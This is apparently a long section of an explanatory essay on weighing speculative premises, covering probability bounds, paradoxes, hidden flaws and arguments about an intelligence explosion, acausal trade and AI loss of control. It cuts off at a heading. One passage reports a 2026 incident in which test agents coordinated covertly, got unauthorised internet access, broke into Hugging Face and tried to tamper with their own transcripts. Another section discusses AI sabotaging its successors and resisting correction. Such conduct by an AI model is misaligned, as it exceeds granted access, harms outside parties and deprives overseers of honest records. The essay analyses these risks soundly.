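| Intelligence explosion | AI can help to build better AI, which helps more in turn | Widely accepted | All but one or two of the 25 people whom Field and colleagues interviewed; 2.9% in the Cybernews poll said "never" |
| Intelligence explosion | AI will do nearly all AI research within a few years | Disputed | Interviews, in which company researchers and academics disagreed about the obstacles; published positions on the date |
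| Intelligence explosion | If AI did nearly all research, technology could advance ten times as fast within five years | Disputed | AI Impacts, 2023: 29% put the chance above 60%, and 47% put it at 40% or less |
| Intelligence explosion | Technology would speed up dramatically within thirty years of machines that outdo people at every task | Widely accepted | AI Impacts, 2023: median chance of 80% |
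| Intelligence explosion | Machines vastly better than people at every profession would soon follow | Disputed | AI Impacts, 2023: median chance of 10% within two years and 60% within thirty |
| Intelligence explosion | AI progress would keep accelerating with outside inputs fixed | Disputed | Published positions; estimates of the returns to research fall on both sides of 1 |
| Intelligence explosion | AI capability would actually become infinite by a fixed date | Held by few | Published positions |
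| Computable multiverse | One program can generate every computable history, given unlimited time and memory | Widely accepted | Mathematical proof |
| Computable multiverse | A program could generate the exact history of our universe | Disputed | Published positions |
| Computable multiverse | There are other universes of some kind | Disputed | PhilPapers, 2020, on fine-tuning; *Nature*, 2025, on many worlds |
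| Computable multiverse | Whatever exists mathematically also exists physically | Held by few | Published positions; Platonism, which is much weaker, is itself disputed |
| Computable multiverse | Every computable universe exists | Held by few | Published positions; about 5% of philosophers hold Lewis's wider view |
| Computable multiverse | We know the right measure over these universes | Held by few | Published positions; Tegmark himself called this problem unsolved |

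## Can a reasoner accept a premise and still reject a conclusion drawn from it?

A reasoner can accept a premise and consistently reject a conclusion drawn from it, unless the premise alone entails the conclusion. In that case, the conclusion is true whenever the premise is, so it must be at least as probable. For example, the computable multiverse entails that there is a universe consisting only of a grid that follows Conway's Game of Life. Someone with a credence of 0.3 in the multiverse can't consistently give this grid universe a credence of 0.1. They have to raise the second number or lower the first. They may give the grid universe more than 0.3, since it could exist even if most other computable universes did not.

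A reasoner who accepts a premise has to accept what it entails only after noticing the entailment. A student who accepts the axioms of geometry can reasonably doubt a theorem until someone shows them the proof.

Most arguments also need auxiliary premises, and a reasoner can reject the conclusion by doubting one of those. Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, compares two arguments. In the first, your credence that Mary will outscore John in a test is 0.9, and your credence that John will outscore Sue is 0.8. Your credence that Mary will outscore Sue then has to be at least 0.7, because it is true by arithmetic that anyone who outscores John also outscores everyone John outscores. In the second, you have the same credences that Mary will beat John at tennis and that John will beat Sue, but you can still be certain that Mary will lose to Sue. The tennis argument needs the auxiliary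 premise that anyone who beats John also beats everyone John beats. That premise may be false, and a person who rejects the conclusion can name it as the one they doubt.

### How small doubts add up

Edgington explains the figure of 0.7 with a matchbox. Two matches, one 0.9 and the other 0.8 times the length of the box, lie lengthwise inside it. Their combined length is 1.7 times that of the box, so they must overlap by at least 0.7 of its length. The lengths of the matches represent the probabilities of the two premises, and the overlap represents the probability that both are true.

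The general rule is Adams's bound, after the philosopher Ernest Adams, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits Patrick Suppes with establishing it first, in 1966. If *U* is the improbability of a statement, meaning 1 minus its probability, then in any valid argument from premises *A*<sub>1</sub> to *A*<sub>*n*</sub> to a conclusion *C*,

$$U(C) \le U(A_1) + U(A_2) + \dots + U(A_n)$$

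The conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false, and the probability of that is at most the sum of the probabilities that each premise is false.

Suppose a valid argument has three premises, each with a credence of 0.9, and a conclusion that is true only if all three premises are. Each premise has a 0.1 chance of being false, so the conclusion's probability is at least 0.7. It is exactly 0.7 if no two premises can be false together. If the premises are independent, it is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.729. If they are either all true or all false, it is 0.9.

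Someone who accepts every claim with a credence above 0.85 therefore accepts each premise but, if the premises are independent, does not accept the conclusion. This is consistent. They haven't rejected the conclusion, because they still think it more likely than not. If rejecting a claim means giving it a credence below 0.15, the improbabilities of the three premises must add up to more than 0.85, so at least one premise must have a credence below about 0.72. A person who firmly rejects the conclusion of a short argument therefore seriously doubts at least one premise, and should be able to say which.

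When an argument has more premises, smaller doubts about each one can make its conclusion improbable. Adams and Levine showed in 1975 that if an argument needs all its premises, the conclusion's improbability can be as high as the sum of the premises' improbabilities, up to 1. The conclusion can therefore have probability zero even if it follows from ten premises at 0.9 each, or a hundred at 0.99. Adams and Levine added that people who reason from only two, three or four premises are unlikely to reach highly improbable conclusions.

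Premises that an argument could do without should count for less. Chalmers, for instance, gave two separate reasons to expect human-level AI, one from brain simulation and one from evolution. Suppose an argument needs one premise with a credence of 0.9 and either of two others with a credence of 0.8 each. Its conclusion can be false only if the first premise is false or both of the others are, so the conclusion's improbability is at most 0.1 + 0.2, and its probability is at least 0.7. Adding up all three improbabilities would guarantee a probability of only 0.5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a refined version of the bound that gives less weight to premises the argument could do without.

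### The lottery and the preface

The philosopher Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox is an extreme case of doubts adding up. In a fair lottery with a million tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.999999 probability of losing. Someone who accepts every claim with a probability above 0.85 accepts, for each ticket, that it will lose. Together, these claims entail that no ticket will win, which the person knows is false. Adams's bound permits this result because a million improbabilities of one in a million add up to 1.

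In the paradox of the preface, which David Makinson published in 1965, an author believes every statement in her book but writes in the preface that the book must contain a mistake. She may well be justified in both beliefs. If the book makes 1,000 independent statements and she has a credence of 0.995 in each, the chance that all of them are true is about 0.7%.

Both paradoxes come from combining two rules. One is to accept whatever is probable enough, and the other is to accept whatever follows from what you have accepted. Edgington argues that degrees of belief explain why the second rule seems right but fails. Combining two nearly certain claims loses very little certainty, but repeating the step a million times can lose all of it.

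These paradoxes show that a person may reasonably reject the conclusion of a very long argument without being able to name a faulty premise, because small doubts about each premise add up. They don't justify dismissing a short argument by saying that there must be a mistake somewhere. The author's book almost certainly contains a mistake, but if an argument has three premises, each with a probability of 0.9, the chance that at least one is false is at most 30%.

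### Premises that make a conclusion more likely

A premise can also support a conclusion without guaranteeing it. The reasoner then needs one credence in the conclusion *C* on the assumption that the premise *A* is true, and another on the assumption that it is false. The law of total probability combines them:

$$P(C) = P(C \mid A)\,P(A) + P(C \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

Suppose a reasoner assigns the premise a credence of 0.5, and the conclusion a credence of 0.2 if the premise is true and 0.01 if it is false. The reasoner's overall credence in the conclusion is then 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.105.

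This reasoner can consistently reject the conclusion even though they think the premise is as likely as not, and that the conclusion is twenty times as likely if the premise is true as if it is false. Better evidence for the premise would not change their mind, since even certainty about it would raise the conclusion's probability only to 0.2. To persuade them, an advocate would have to defend the auxiliary premises that lead from the premise to the conclusion.

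The result is only as reliable as the credences that go into it. In *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, Thorstad objects to authors who assign a "nontrivial" probability to a bold claim without offering substantial new evidence for it. A credence of 0.5 in a speculative premise needs a defence just as a credence of 0.05 would, even though it may look like a neutral starting point.

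### Accepting a premise for the sake of argument

So far, "accepting" a premise has meant having a high enough credence in it. Philosophers also use the word for an attitude that doesn't require belief. In *Inquiry* (1984), Robert Stalnaker described acceptance as treating a statement as true for some purpose and ignoring the possibility that it is false. In *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), L. Jonathan Cohen defined belief as an involuntary disposition to feel that something is true, and acceptance as a voluntary policy of using it as a premise. A defence lawyer preparing a case can accept that the client is innocent while privately believing the opposite.

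Cohen held that people who accept a premise in this sense commit themselves to accepting whatever they can see follows from it. A person who grants a premise for the sake of argument therefore has to grant its consequences too, but only during the exercise. Afterwards they are committed only to the claim that if the premise is true, so is the conclusion. For example, someone might have a credence of 0.2 in a premise, and their credence in the conclusion might be 0.9 if the premise is true and 0.05 if it is false. They can treat the conclusion as settled while exploring the premise, but once they stop, their credence in it should be 0.22.

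People who reason from a premise can easily forget that they only assumed it. A group might assume rapid AI progress in order to plan for it, and later cite the plan as evidence that rapid progress is coming. The opposite mistake is to refuse to consider what would follow from a premise because it seems false, when working out its consequences may be the best way to show that it is false.

### Reasoning backwards from an incredible conclusion

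If a premise entails a conclusion and the conclusion is false, the premise must be false too. The British philosopher G. E. Moore used this kind of reasoning against sceptics about knowledge. In lectures in 1910 and 1911, he discussed some of David Hume's principles, which implied that Moore could not know that the pencil in front of him existed. Moore replied that he did know this, so Hume's principles were false. A sceptic would accept that the principles conflict with Moore's claim to know, but would give up the claim and keep the principles.

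The argument alone doesn't determine which claim to give up. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.9 in a premise and 0.01 in a conclusion, and at first sees no connection between them. Their credence that the premise is true and the conclusion false is then 0.9 × 0.99, or 0.891. When a proof shows them that this combination is impossible, they discard it and rescale the other combinations, which had a total credence of 0.109. Their credence in the premise falls to 0.08, and their credence in the conclusion rises to 0.09. The table compares this person with another who started with less doubt about the conclusion.

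| | Credence in premise before | Credence in conclusion before | Credence in premise after | Credence in conclusion after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the conclusion incredible | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Finds the conclusion unlikely | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.73 | 0.81 |

The first person responds to the proof by giving up the premise and the second by accepting the conclusion, and both responses are correct.

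Moore is better known for a 1939 lecture in which he held up his hands and argued that since here was one hand and here was another, external things exist. Most people feel that something is wrong with this proof. Pryor (2004) argues in *What's Wrong with Moore's Argument?* that the reasoning can add to a person's justification for believing in an external world. Its weakness is that it can't persuade anyone who doubts that such a world exists, because they will also doubt that the hands exist. Moore struggled to say when an argument assumes what it sets out to prove. According to Doulas in *Moore's Fourth Condition*, Moore considered requiring that people be able to know the premises independently of the conclusion, but found that this excluded some good everyday proofs and didn't explain what was wrong with the bad ones.

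Similarly, someone who rejects a premise because it leads to a conclusion they find unbelievable may be right to do so and still have no argument that would persuade an opponent who finds the conclusion believable.

In 2005, Thomas Kelly defended a general version of Moore's policy, on which we should give up a general principle when it conflicts with a judgment about a particular case. The parody about superteachers works this way. Hardly anyone believes in a teaching explosion, so the principle that better teachers produce proportionately better teachers must be wrong. Susanna Rinard replies in *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense* that science has often overturned common sense, and that scientific arguments always rely on some philosophical assumptions. If those arguments succeed, at least some philosophical assumptions deserve more confidence than the common-sense beliefs they help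 overturn, such as the once-obvious belief that the ground beneath us stands still.

Rejecting a premise because its conclusion seems incredible may be justified or evasive, depending on why it seems so. Moore could see the pencil, which gave him evidence that it existed. Similarly, if a measure over universes implied that nearly all observers see chaos, the order everyone sees would be evidence against that measure. But nobody has observed the next thirty years. Someone who says it would be absurd for AI to make a decade of progress in one year is reporting a reaction, which is evidence only if such reactions have been reliable about similar questions.

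Another sign of evasion is giving up a premise only when its conclusions are unwelcome. A person who rejects a measure because it predicts chaos can't then use the same measure to argue that the universe will last a long time. Someone who rejects a conclusion drawn from several premises also has to decide which of them to doubt. If they are certain that the conclusion is false, then by Adams's bound the improbabilities of the premises must add up to at least 1.

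Rejecting a conclusion gives much less reason to doubt the premise when the premise only makes the conclusion more likely. In the example where the conclusion had a credence of 0.105, learning for certain that it was false would lower the credence in the premise only from 0.5 to about 0.45.

### Flaws that nobody has found

It can be reasonable for a reasoner to disbelieve a conclusion without finding anything wrong with the argument for it, because the argument may contain a mistake that nobody has noticed. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) examines this possibility for scientific reports about catastrophic risks. If a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that is the chance *if the report's argument is sound*. To find the overall chance, a reader has to use the law of total probability with the argument's soundness as the premise, which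 means also counting the chance of a catastrophe if the argument is unsound.

In their example, the argument looks very solid, so the reader gives it only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is also one in a thousand. The overall chance of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

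One in a thousand may be too low an estimate of the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in the top journals do. Many papers also contain errors that don't lead to a retraction. In a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results were flawed, mostly because of rounding and copying mistakes.

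To estimate the chance that an argument is sound, Ord and colleagues divide it into a theory, a model that applies the theory to the case at hand, and the calculations. The theory and the model need only be accurate enough for the question, as Newton's mechanics is for many purposes. Because a calculation can be correct whether or not the model is any good,

$$P(\text{sound}) = P(\text{theory}) \times P(\text{model} \mid \text{theory}) \times P(\text{calculations})$$

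An argument for an intelligence explosion might use Jones's equation as its theory and a model in which AI labour replaces human researchers. Suppose a reasoner has invented credences of 0.8 in the theory, 0.7 in the model if the theory is adequate, and 0.95 in the calculations. The argument then has a chance of about 0.53 of being sound. If the reasoner would give an explosion a probability of 0.99 if the argument were sound and 0.3 if it failed, their credence should be 0.53 × 0.99 + 0.47 × 0.3, or about 0.67. Allowing for hidden flaws therefore makes very high or very low estimates less extreme.

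The reasoner can't dismiss the conclusion altogether just because the argument might be flawed. In this example, the credence can't fall below 0.52, even if an explosion is impossible whenever the argument fails. To justify a lower credence, the reasoner has to give a reason to think the theory, the model or the calculations are less reliable than the example assumes.

The effect of hidden flaws is also easy to exaggerate. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared might destroy the Earth. It suggests a one in ten or one in a hundred chance that the collider's safety assessment was wrong, and concludes that this chance mostly determines the upper limit on the risk. But the risk can be far below that limit. If the assessment had a one in a hundred chance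 of being wrong, and a wrong assessment meant a one in a million chance of disaster, the possibility of error would add only one in a hundred million to the risk.

A second argument for the same conclusion helps if it is independent of the first. Two independent arguments, each with a one in ten chance of being flawed, have a one in a hundred chance of both being flawed. The improvement is smaller if the arguments share an assumption that might be false.

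### Declining an argument without refuting it

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander defended a more radical response in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013). He read a book by Immanuel Velikovsky, who proposed a drastic revision of ancient history, and found it obviously correct. The rebuttals then seemed just as obviously correct, until the replies to them convinced him again. He stopped going back and forth after reading other unorthodox authors. Each seemed to have overwhelming evidence, but their theories contradicted one another, so at least some of these convincing arguments had to be wrong. Alexander concluded that he couldn't judge arguments in this field and decided to trust professional archaeologists.

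He supports this decision with probability theory. If false theories come with convincing arguments as often as true ones do, a convincing argument is no evidence for its conclusion, and the reader should keep the credence they started with. A reader who gives a theory a credence of 0.01 should stay at 0.01 after reading a convincing argument for it if 90% of true theories and 90% of false ones have such arguments. If 90% of true theories but only 30% of false ones have them, the credence should rise to about 0.03.

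This reasoning supports keeping one's earlier credence but not lowering it to zero. Alexander goes further, writing that he would refuse to admit "even the slightest possibility" that such an argument was right. But he limits the policy to fields he knows little about that are notorious for deceptive arguments. In most other cases he trusts his own judgment. He is also glad that some people take strange arguments seriously, because only they can discover that a basic belief is wrong.

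Alexander observes that even very clever people decline to accept some arguments. He had never heard a coherent objection to Nick Bostrom's argument that we may be living in a simulation, or to the doomsday argument, which infers from our place in the order of human births that humanity may end fairly soon. Yet he had never met anyone who fully accepted these arguments and lived accordingly. His observation doesn't show that people are right to decline such arguments.

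His policy also works better when there are experts to trust. Archaeologists broadly agree that Velikovsky was wrong. The AI researchers in the AI Impacts survey were divided over the argument for an intelligence explosion, so someone who defers to them should have a middling credence in it rather than firmly reject it. Very few experts have published a view on the computable multiverse.

*Biased information as anti-information*, an essay on the website of the writer Gwern Branwen, explains that an argument can even count against its own conclusion when someone selects which arguments to present. Suppose advocates have a strong argument 80% of the time when their position is true and 40% of the time when it is false, and always use a strong argument if they have one. If a well-informed advocate offers only a weak argument, a listener who gave the position a 50% chance of being true should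 lower that to 25%.

### Splitting a claim into too many stages

Asking which premise a doubter rejects has its own risk. Yudkowsky warned that almost any claim can seem improbable if someone divides it into enough stages and multiplies their probabilities, which he called the multiple-stage fallacy. *Multiple stage fallacy* recounts his main example, an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination for president and gave him at best a 50% chance at each, which made his overall chance less than 2%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the stages, and prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of winning the nomination, whereas Silver's figures for the last two stages would have implied 25%.

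Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes the three mistakes that Yudkowsky had in mind. The most important is forgetting that the probability of each stage should assume success at all the earlier ones. People also overlook other routes to the same outcome, and they tend to choose middling probabilities, so adding stages can bring the overall probability close to zero.

The first mistake can make a large difference. Suppose a candidate has a 30% chance of being truly popular. If he is, he has a 95% chance of passing each of six stages, and if not, a 30% chance. Before the contest, his chance of passing any given stage is about 50%. Multiplying that chance across all six stages gives about 1.5%, but his actual chance of passing them all is about 22%, because he is likely to do so if he is popular. After he has passed four stages, he is almost certainly popular, and his chance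 of passing the next is about 94%.

Multiplying the probabilities of successive stages gives the right answer if the probabilities are right, so Yudkowsky went too far in concluding that nobody should reason this way. Kaufman makes a better case for using the method carefully. Yudkowsky had also criticised his estimate of the probability that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope that someone will revive them later, would work. Kaufman had made each probability conditional on success at the earlier stages, and had considered other routes and found them too unlikely to matter. He wanted cryonics to work and had decided in advance how high the probability had to be for him to sign up. He admits that it is hard to imagine an earlier success vividly enough to revise the later probabilities as much as one should. But he points out that businesses routinely estimate how many potential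 customers will buy something by multiplying the fractions who pass each step, and that these estimates do fairly well.

Advocates can make the corresponding mistake by listing many ways an event could happen. If ten independent routes each have a 10% chance of succeeding, there is a 65% chance that at least one will. But if a single obstacle could block all ten, the true chance may be little more than 10%.

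## Which conclusions about the future have been drawn from these premises, and do they follow?

Neither hypothesis entails much about the future on its own. People have used them to argue that humanity will lose control of AI, that we should cooperate with civilisations we can never contact, that a godlike being exists, and that a future AI will punish people who did not help to create it. All four conclusions need additional premises, which are marked in the lists below.

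### From an explosion to a loss of control

Someone who forecasts that an intelligence explosion will end in disaster needs at least five premises:

1. An intelligence explosion will happen.
2. It will produce AI systems that outperform people in most fields, not just in a few such as mathematics (auxiliary).
3. Some of these systems will pursue goals that conflict with what people want (auxiliary).
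4. People will fail to notice and correct this in time (auxiliary).
5. The systems will be able to resist attempts to stop them (auxiliary).
6. So people will lose control of advanced AI.

The argument depends mostly on premises 3 to 5, because a fast improvement in AI's abilities doesn't determine its goals or whether people can correct them. Chan and colleagues argue only that what these premises describe *could* happen. As AI takes over research, people could lose the opportunity and the expertise to find problems, and nobody yet knows how to use AI reliably to oversee other AI. A system with unintended goals could also sabotage the development of its successors.

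They also cite an incident from July 2026. OpenAI had given roughly 1,200 AI agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, obtained unauthorised internet access, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the transcripts of their own actions. This is good evidence that containment can fail, but the forecast depends on a failure that people cannot reverse.

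Someone can therefore accept that an explosion is coming and still doubt any of the later premises. Chan and colleagues themselves call the impacts uncertain. AI might surpass people in narrow fields long before it does in general, which would give society more time, and it might also speed up safety research.

Loss of control is one of three risks they describe, and each needs different auxiliary premises.

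| Risk | What it needs besides an explosion | Why it might not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Change outpaces society's ability to adapt | AI speeds up threats more than defences | Defences may keep pace, especially against purely digital threats |
| People lose oversight and control of AI | AI systems pursue unintended goals, and people can't correct them | AI may help people make AI safer |
| Checks on power erode | A state, company or branch of government gets far ahead and uses its lead | Rivals may soon have similar AI |

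Viruses and vaccines illustrate the first row. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each person. In the last row, a perfectly obedient AI could help its owner seize power, so solving the problem of control would not remove this risk.

### Why preparation needs less than a forecast

Chan and colleagues do not conclude that a catastrophe will happen. They conclude that governments should urgently prepare for an intelligence explosion, and that argument has a much weaker first premise:

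1. An intelligence explosion in the coming years is a real possibility.
2. It could do severe harm (auxiliary).
3. Some measures would reduce that harm (auxiliary).
4. Governments could not put these measures in place in time if they waited for the explosion to begin (auxiliary).
5. The measures are worth their cost even though the explosion may never happen (auxiliary).
6. So governments should start now.

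Someone can think an intelligence explosion unlikely and still want a plan for it, just as office workers practise leaving a building without believing that it will burn down.

The urgency comes from premise 4, because legal and institutional safeguards can take years to set up and an explosion might leave only months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, illustrates this with a thought experiment in which the century after 1925 happens ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if he and his colleagues had had to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a far riskier course.

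*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* starts from a "serious chance" of AI far smarter than people within a decade. It argues that such AI would probably drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years. A reader who thinks that estimate is too high can still accept the argument for preparing.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that even if people keep control of superintelligent AI, they can't leave all the remaining problems for it to solve. Some problems will arrive before such AI does, and some solutions, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only beforehand. The second point seems right, since a company or country with a decisive lead has little reason to share power.

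The best place for a doubter to stop is premise 5, because the measures differ greatly in cost. Chan and colleagues sort them into three priorities:

- To gain visibility, governments could require AI companies to report how much of their research AI does, how they divide spending between staff, experiments and AI labour, and what incidents their internal systems cause.
- To steer and constrain an explosion, they could limit how far capabilities may rise within a given period, arrange ways to pause particular work in data centres, and develop tools to verify international agreements.
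- To adapt, they could write emergency plans, stockpile defences against engineered diseases, and make sure that AI used by governments respects the law.

Reporting is a fairly small burden and would help settle whether an explosion is likely. Defences against engineered diseases are useful even without an explosion. Limits on capabilities could delay medical and other benefits, and Chan and colleagues warn that a government could abuse badly designed rules to slow every company except a favoured one. Someone who gives an explosion a 5% chance might reasonably support reporting but oppose limits, while someone who gives it a 50% chance might support both.

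### Caplan's answer to Yudkowsky

The economist Bryan Caplan showed in March 2016 how to dissent from such an argument one premise at a time. Yudkowsky had asked which of these four statements he denied:

1. An AI can have any goal and is not automatically nice.
2. An AI doesn't have to hate people to hurt them. If its goal were to make paperclips, for example, it would have a reason to take resources that people need.
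3. AI might gain abilities very rapidly, or become vastly more capable than people.
4. Unfriendly AI is therefore a critical problem.

Caplan agreed that AI is not automatically nice and accepted the second statement. He rejected the third "at least in spirit", because he thought Hanson had won the debate with Yudkowsky about sudden gains in AI. He added that almost anything is a "possibility", and asked for a probability and a time frame. Yudkowsky conceded that only probabilities matter, but insisted that nobody could name a year with any confidence. He did say he would be "pretty shocked" if life was still going on as before two years after an AI could pass for human in any one-hour conversation, however demanding.

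Caplan also denied that the conclusion follows. He argued that no creature is automatically nice, so the first statement gives little reason to worry. The argument needs a stronger premise, that AI has a non-trivial chance of being dangerously nasty. Caplan found this plausible too, but only because governments would build nasty AI on purpose, and that prospect scared him no more than nasty governments already did.

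A reader called John noticed that this position is in tension with Caplan's admission that an AI with a harmless-sounding goal could have reason to hurt people. If so, somebody might build a dangerous AI by accident. Caplan can answer this objection only if such an AI would be too weak to do much damage, and that depends on his doubt about rapid gains. His whole position therefore depends on the third statement. METR later found that AI progress at Anthropic has nearly doubled in pace, which is some evidence against him, but a doubling is still far from the gains Yudkowsky had in mind.

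Another reader gave each of the four statements a 50% chance at best, multiplied the numbers to get about 6%, and concluded that there was probably nothing to worry about. This may be a case of the multiple-stage fallacy. But even if 6% is right and the forecast is unlikely to come true, a 6% chance of a disaster on this scale would usually be ample reason to prepare.

### Cooperating with agents nobody can contact

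In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld (2017) argues that we should take into account the values of beings too far away for anything we do to ever reach them. He begins with a game adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people each receive a letter and may not communicate. Anyone who replies C, for "cooperate", gives every other player $2. Anyone who replies D, for "defect", gets $5. If all of them defect, each gets $5, and if all cooperate, each gets $38.

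Whatever the others do, a player gets $5 more by defecting. But suppose the players think so much alike that one player's choice is evidence of what the rest will choose. Cooperating then earns a player more on average if it raises the probability that each of the 19 others cooperates by at least 13 percentage points. With a billion other players, an increase of one in 400 million would be enough.

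Oesterheld thinks that we are in a similar position. Imagine someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering remains. She can reduce it a little more, which is worth 1 unit to her, or do something worth 100 units to distant agents who care about art and science. Elsewhere, an art lover in a world full of art could relieve a great deal of suffering at little cost. If they reason alike, each can expect the other to be generous if she is generous herself. His argument has these premises:

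1. The universe contains a vast number of agents whom we can never contact.
2. Some of them reason about such choices much as we do (auxiliary).
3. We should count what our choices tell us about theirs, even though we can't influence them (auxiliary).
4. Many of these similar reasoners have different values from ours (auxiliary).
5. They care about what happens here, and we care about what happens there (auxiliary).
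6. We can find out enough about their values to serve them at a low cost to our own (auxiliary).
7. So we should give their values some weight in our decisions.

This argument does not depend on the computable multiverse, because premise 1 requires only a large number of agents. Oesterheld uses "multiverse" for any sufficiently large universe, including a single infinite space where our laws of physics hold everywhere. An endless cycle of expansion and collapse would also be enough. He regards the collections of universes proposed by Schmidhuber and Tegmark as more speculative and thinks they would complicate the argument. If everything possible happens in some universe whatever we do, it is hard to see why any action is better than another.

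A reasoner can reject premise 3, a claim about rational choice. Causal decision theorists hold that we should judge an action only by what it causes. Suppose that two exact copies of a person play the game and both cooperate. A causal theorist will argue that each copy would have done better by defecting, because the other would have cooperated anyway. Oesterheld admits that no experiment can settle the matter, because the two sides disagree about the results of choices that nobody made.

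There is little evidence on premise 2. When Hofstadter tried a version of the game on 20 friends and colleagues, 14 defected and 6 cooperated, some of them for reasons unrelated to the similarity of the players. Oesterheld concludes that people who take this kind of reasoning seriously probably don't resemble the average person very closely. But a vast universe could still contain a huge number of agents who do resemble them.

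Large numbers of agents don't help to establish premise 4, however. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, suggests that an agent's decisions may be much more closely linked to those of agents who share its values. In the example of the suffering reducer, her values lose 1 unit each time an agent who shares them is generous, and gain 100 each time an agent like the art lover is generous. If her choice is linked to ten agents who share her values for every one who doesn't, her values lose 10 units for every 100 they gain. If the ratio is above 100 to 1, her values lose more from generosity than they gain, however many agents there are.

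*Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* accepts the argument but denies that it changes anything. ECL, short for evidential cooperation in large worlds, is a later name for the idea. To act on the argument, people would have to know which other values their distant counterparts hold, in what proportions, and which actions would serve them. Oesterheld hopes to learn something about this from how evolution and culture shape values, but he doesn't claim to have a detailed picture.

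We also cannot help some distant agents. Oesterheld imagines a species that cares only about its own members, who could not survive under our physical laws, so nothing we do here could benefit it by its own standards. He recommends moral reflection, tolerance of different values, more cooperation on Earth, and care that future AI reasons well about such decisions. This advice is mild enough to follow without accepting the argument. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which published the paper, says in its *Overview* of later work that the topic is not currently one of its priorities.

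### A godlike being made of bargains

Scott Alexander's *The Hour I First Believed* (2018) combines both hypotheses with ideas about bargaining and reaches a much grander conclusion, that a godlike being exists. Alexander published it on 1 April and joked that atheists should speculate about God only on April Fools' Day, when they can say they were kidding. Near the end he adds that reality might be more complex, since we might be living in one of the being's simulations, and that he still needs to think this part through.

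The essay relies on trade without contact, often called acausal trade. Two AIs that can simulate each other perfectly could each work out which deal the other would accept and keep, and carry out their own side without exchanging a message. They might even merge their goals. For example, an AI that wants paperclips and one that wants thumbtacks might both know that the paperclip AI would have a 60% chance of winning a war between them. They could then both become an AI that makes a 60–40 mix of paperclips and thumbtacks.

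Alexander uses a puzzle called counterfactual mugging to explain why powerful AIs would give weak ones an equal say. An infallible predictor tosses a coin. On heads it asks you for $5, and on tails it gives you $1,000,000, but only if you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, being someone who would pay is worth $499,997.50 on average, but once the coin has landed heads, paying just costs you $5. Alexander argues that a designer would want an AI to pay anyway, and that by similar reasoning a powerful AI might treat weak ones generously because it could have been one of them.

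The argument as a whole has seven premises:

1. Every logically coherent mathematical universe exists, and simpler ones exist "more" in some sense.
2. Intelligent life in these universes eventually creates a superintelligent AI, which takes complete control of its universe (auxiliary).
3. These AIs can work out which others exist and what they would agree to (auxiliary).
4. Each does better by joining a pact whose members all adopt the same combined values (auxiliary).
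5. The pact gives the values of weak members full weight (auxiliary).
6. To maximise the total welfare of everyone willing to join is to follow the moral law (auxiliary).
7. The pact can continue people's lives after death by simulating them (auxiliary).
8. So there is an all-powerful, all-knowing, logically necessary being, identical to the moral law, that may reward good people after they die.

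The argument depends most on premises 3 and 4, and both are doubtful. Alexander says that joining the pact is always better, even for a purely selfish AI. But an AI that cares only about its own universe would give up some of what it wants and gain nothing from what others do elsewhere, just like the species that cares only about its own members. So the pact would include at most the AIs that care about other universes.

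To trade without contact, two AIs also have to predict each other, and each prediction depends on the other. Oesterheld notes that this can cause an infinite loop, though researchers have shown that programs that know each other's code can sometimes avoid it. Alexander's AIs first have to work out each other's code by modelling other universes, starting with the simplest. If a program for our physics takes 160,000 bits, as Hutter guessed, there could be around 2<sup>160,000</sup> programs to try before ours. Unless the AIs had a far better method, they would never find our universe and so couldn't reward us.

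Heinen (2022), in *Universes Out of Sync*, makes a different criticism of the essay. He argues that an AI couldn't learn anything from its own perfect simulations, because a perfect simulation of a universe would be a real universe, and real universes can't communicate. The argument fails because Alexander's universes can't communicate only in the sense that nothing connects them, whereas a simulation runs on a computer that the AI can inspect. The AI could still learn from the simulation even if an identical universe were out of reach.

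Heinen's point about imperfect simulations is better. Small errors would grow until the simulation no longer matched the distant universe, and an AI with no access to that universe could never detect this. A trade might still work despite some errors if it depended only on whether the other AI keeps its deals, but a being that knows everything that happens on Earth would need an accurate simulation of Earth. Heinen also doubts that consciousness is mathematical. That doubt matters for the afterlife and for whether everything is mathematics, but AIs could form a pact even if nobody understood consciousness.

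Premise 7 depends on a disputed theory of personal identity. Alexander suggests that if an AI runs a million exact copies of a person, they might all share a single stream of consciousness with the original. Most of the person would then already be inside the simulation, and the stream would continue there when the original died. Someone who thinks that a copy is a different person can accept everything else in the essay and still expect no afterlife.

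Even if all the premises were true, the being would not be all-powerful. Alexander says that it has no direct power in universes that no member of the pact controls, and ours appears to be one of them. The premises also support a narrower morality than they seem to. The pact serves those willing to join it, so an animal that can suffer but cannot bargain might count only if some member happened to care about it.

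### A threat with nothing to gain

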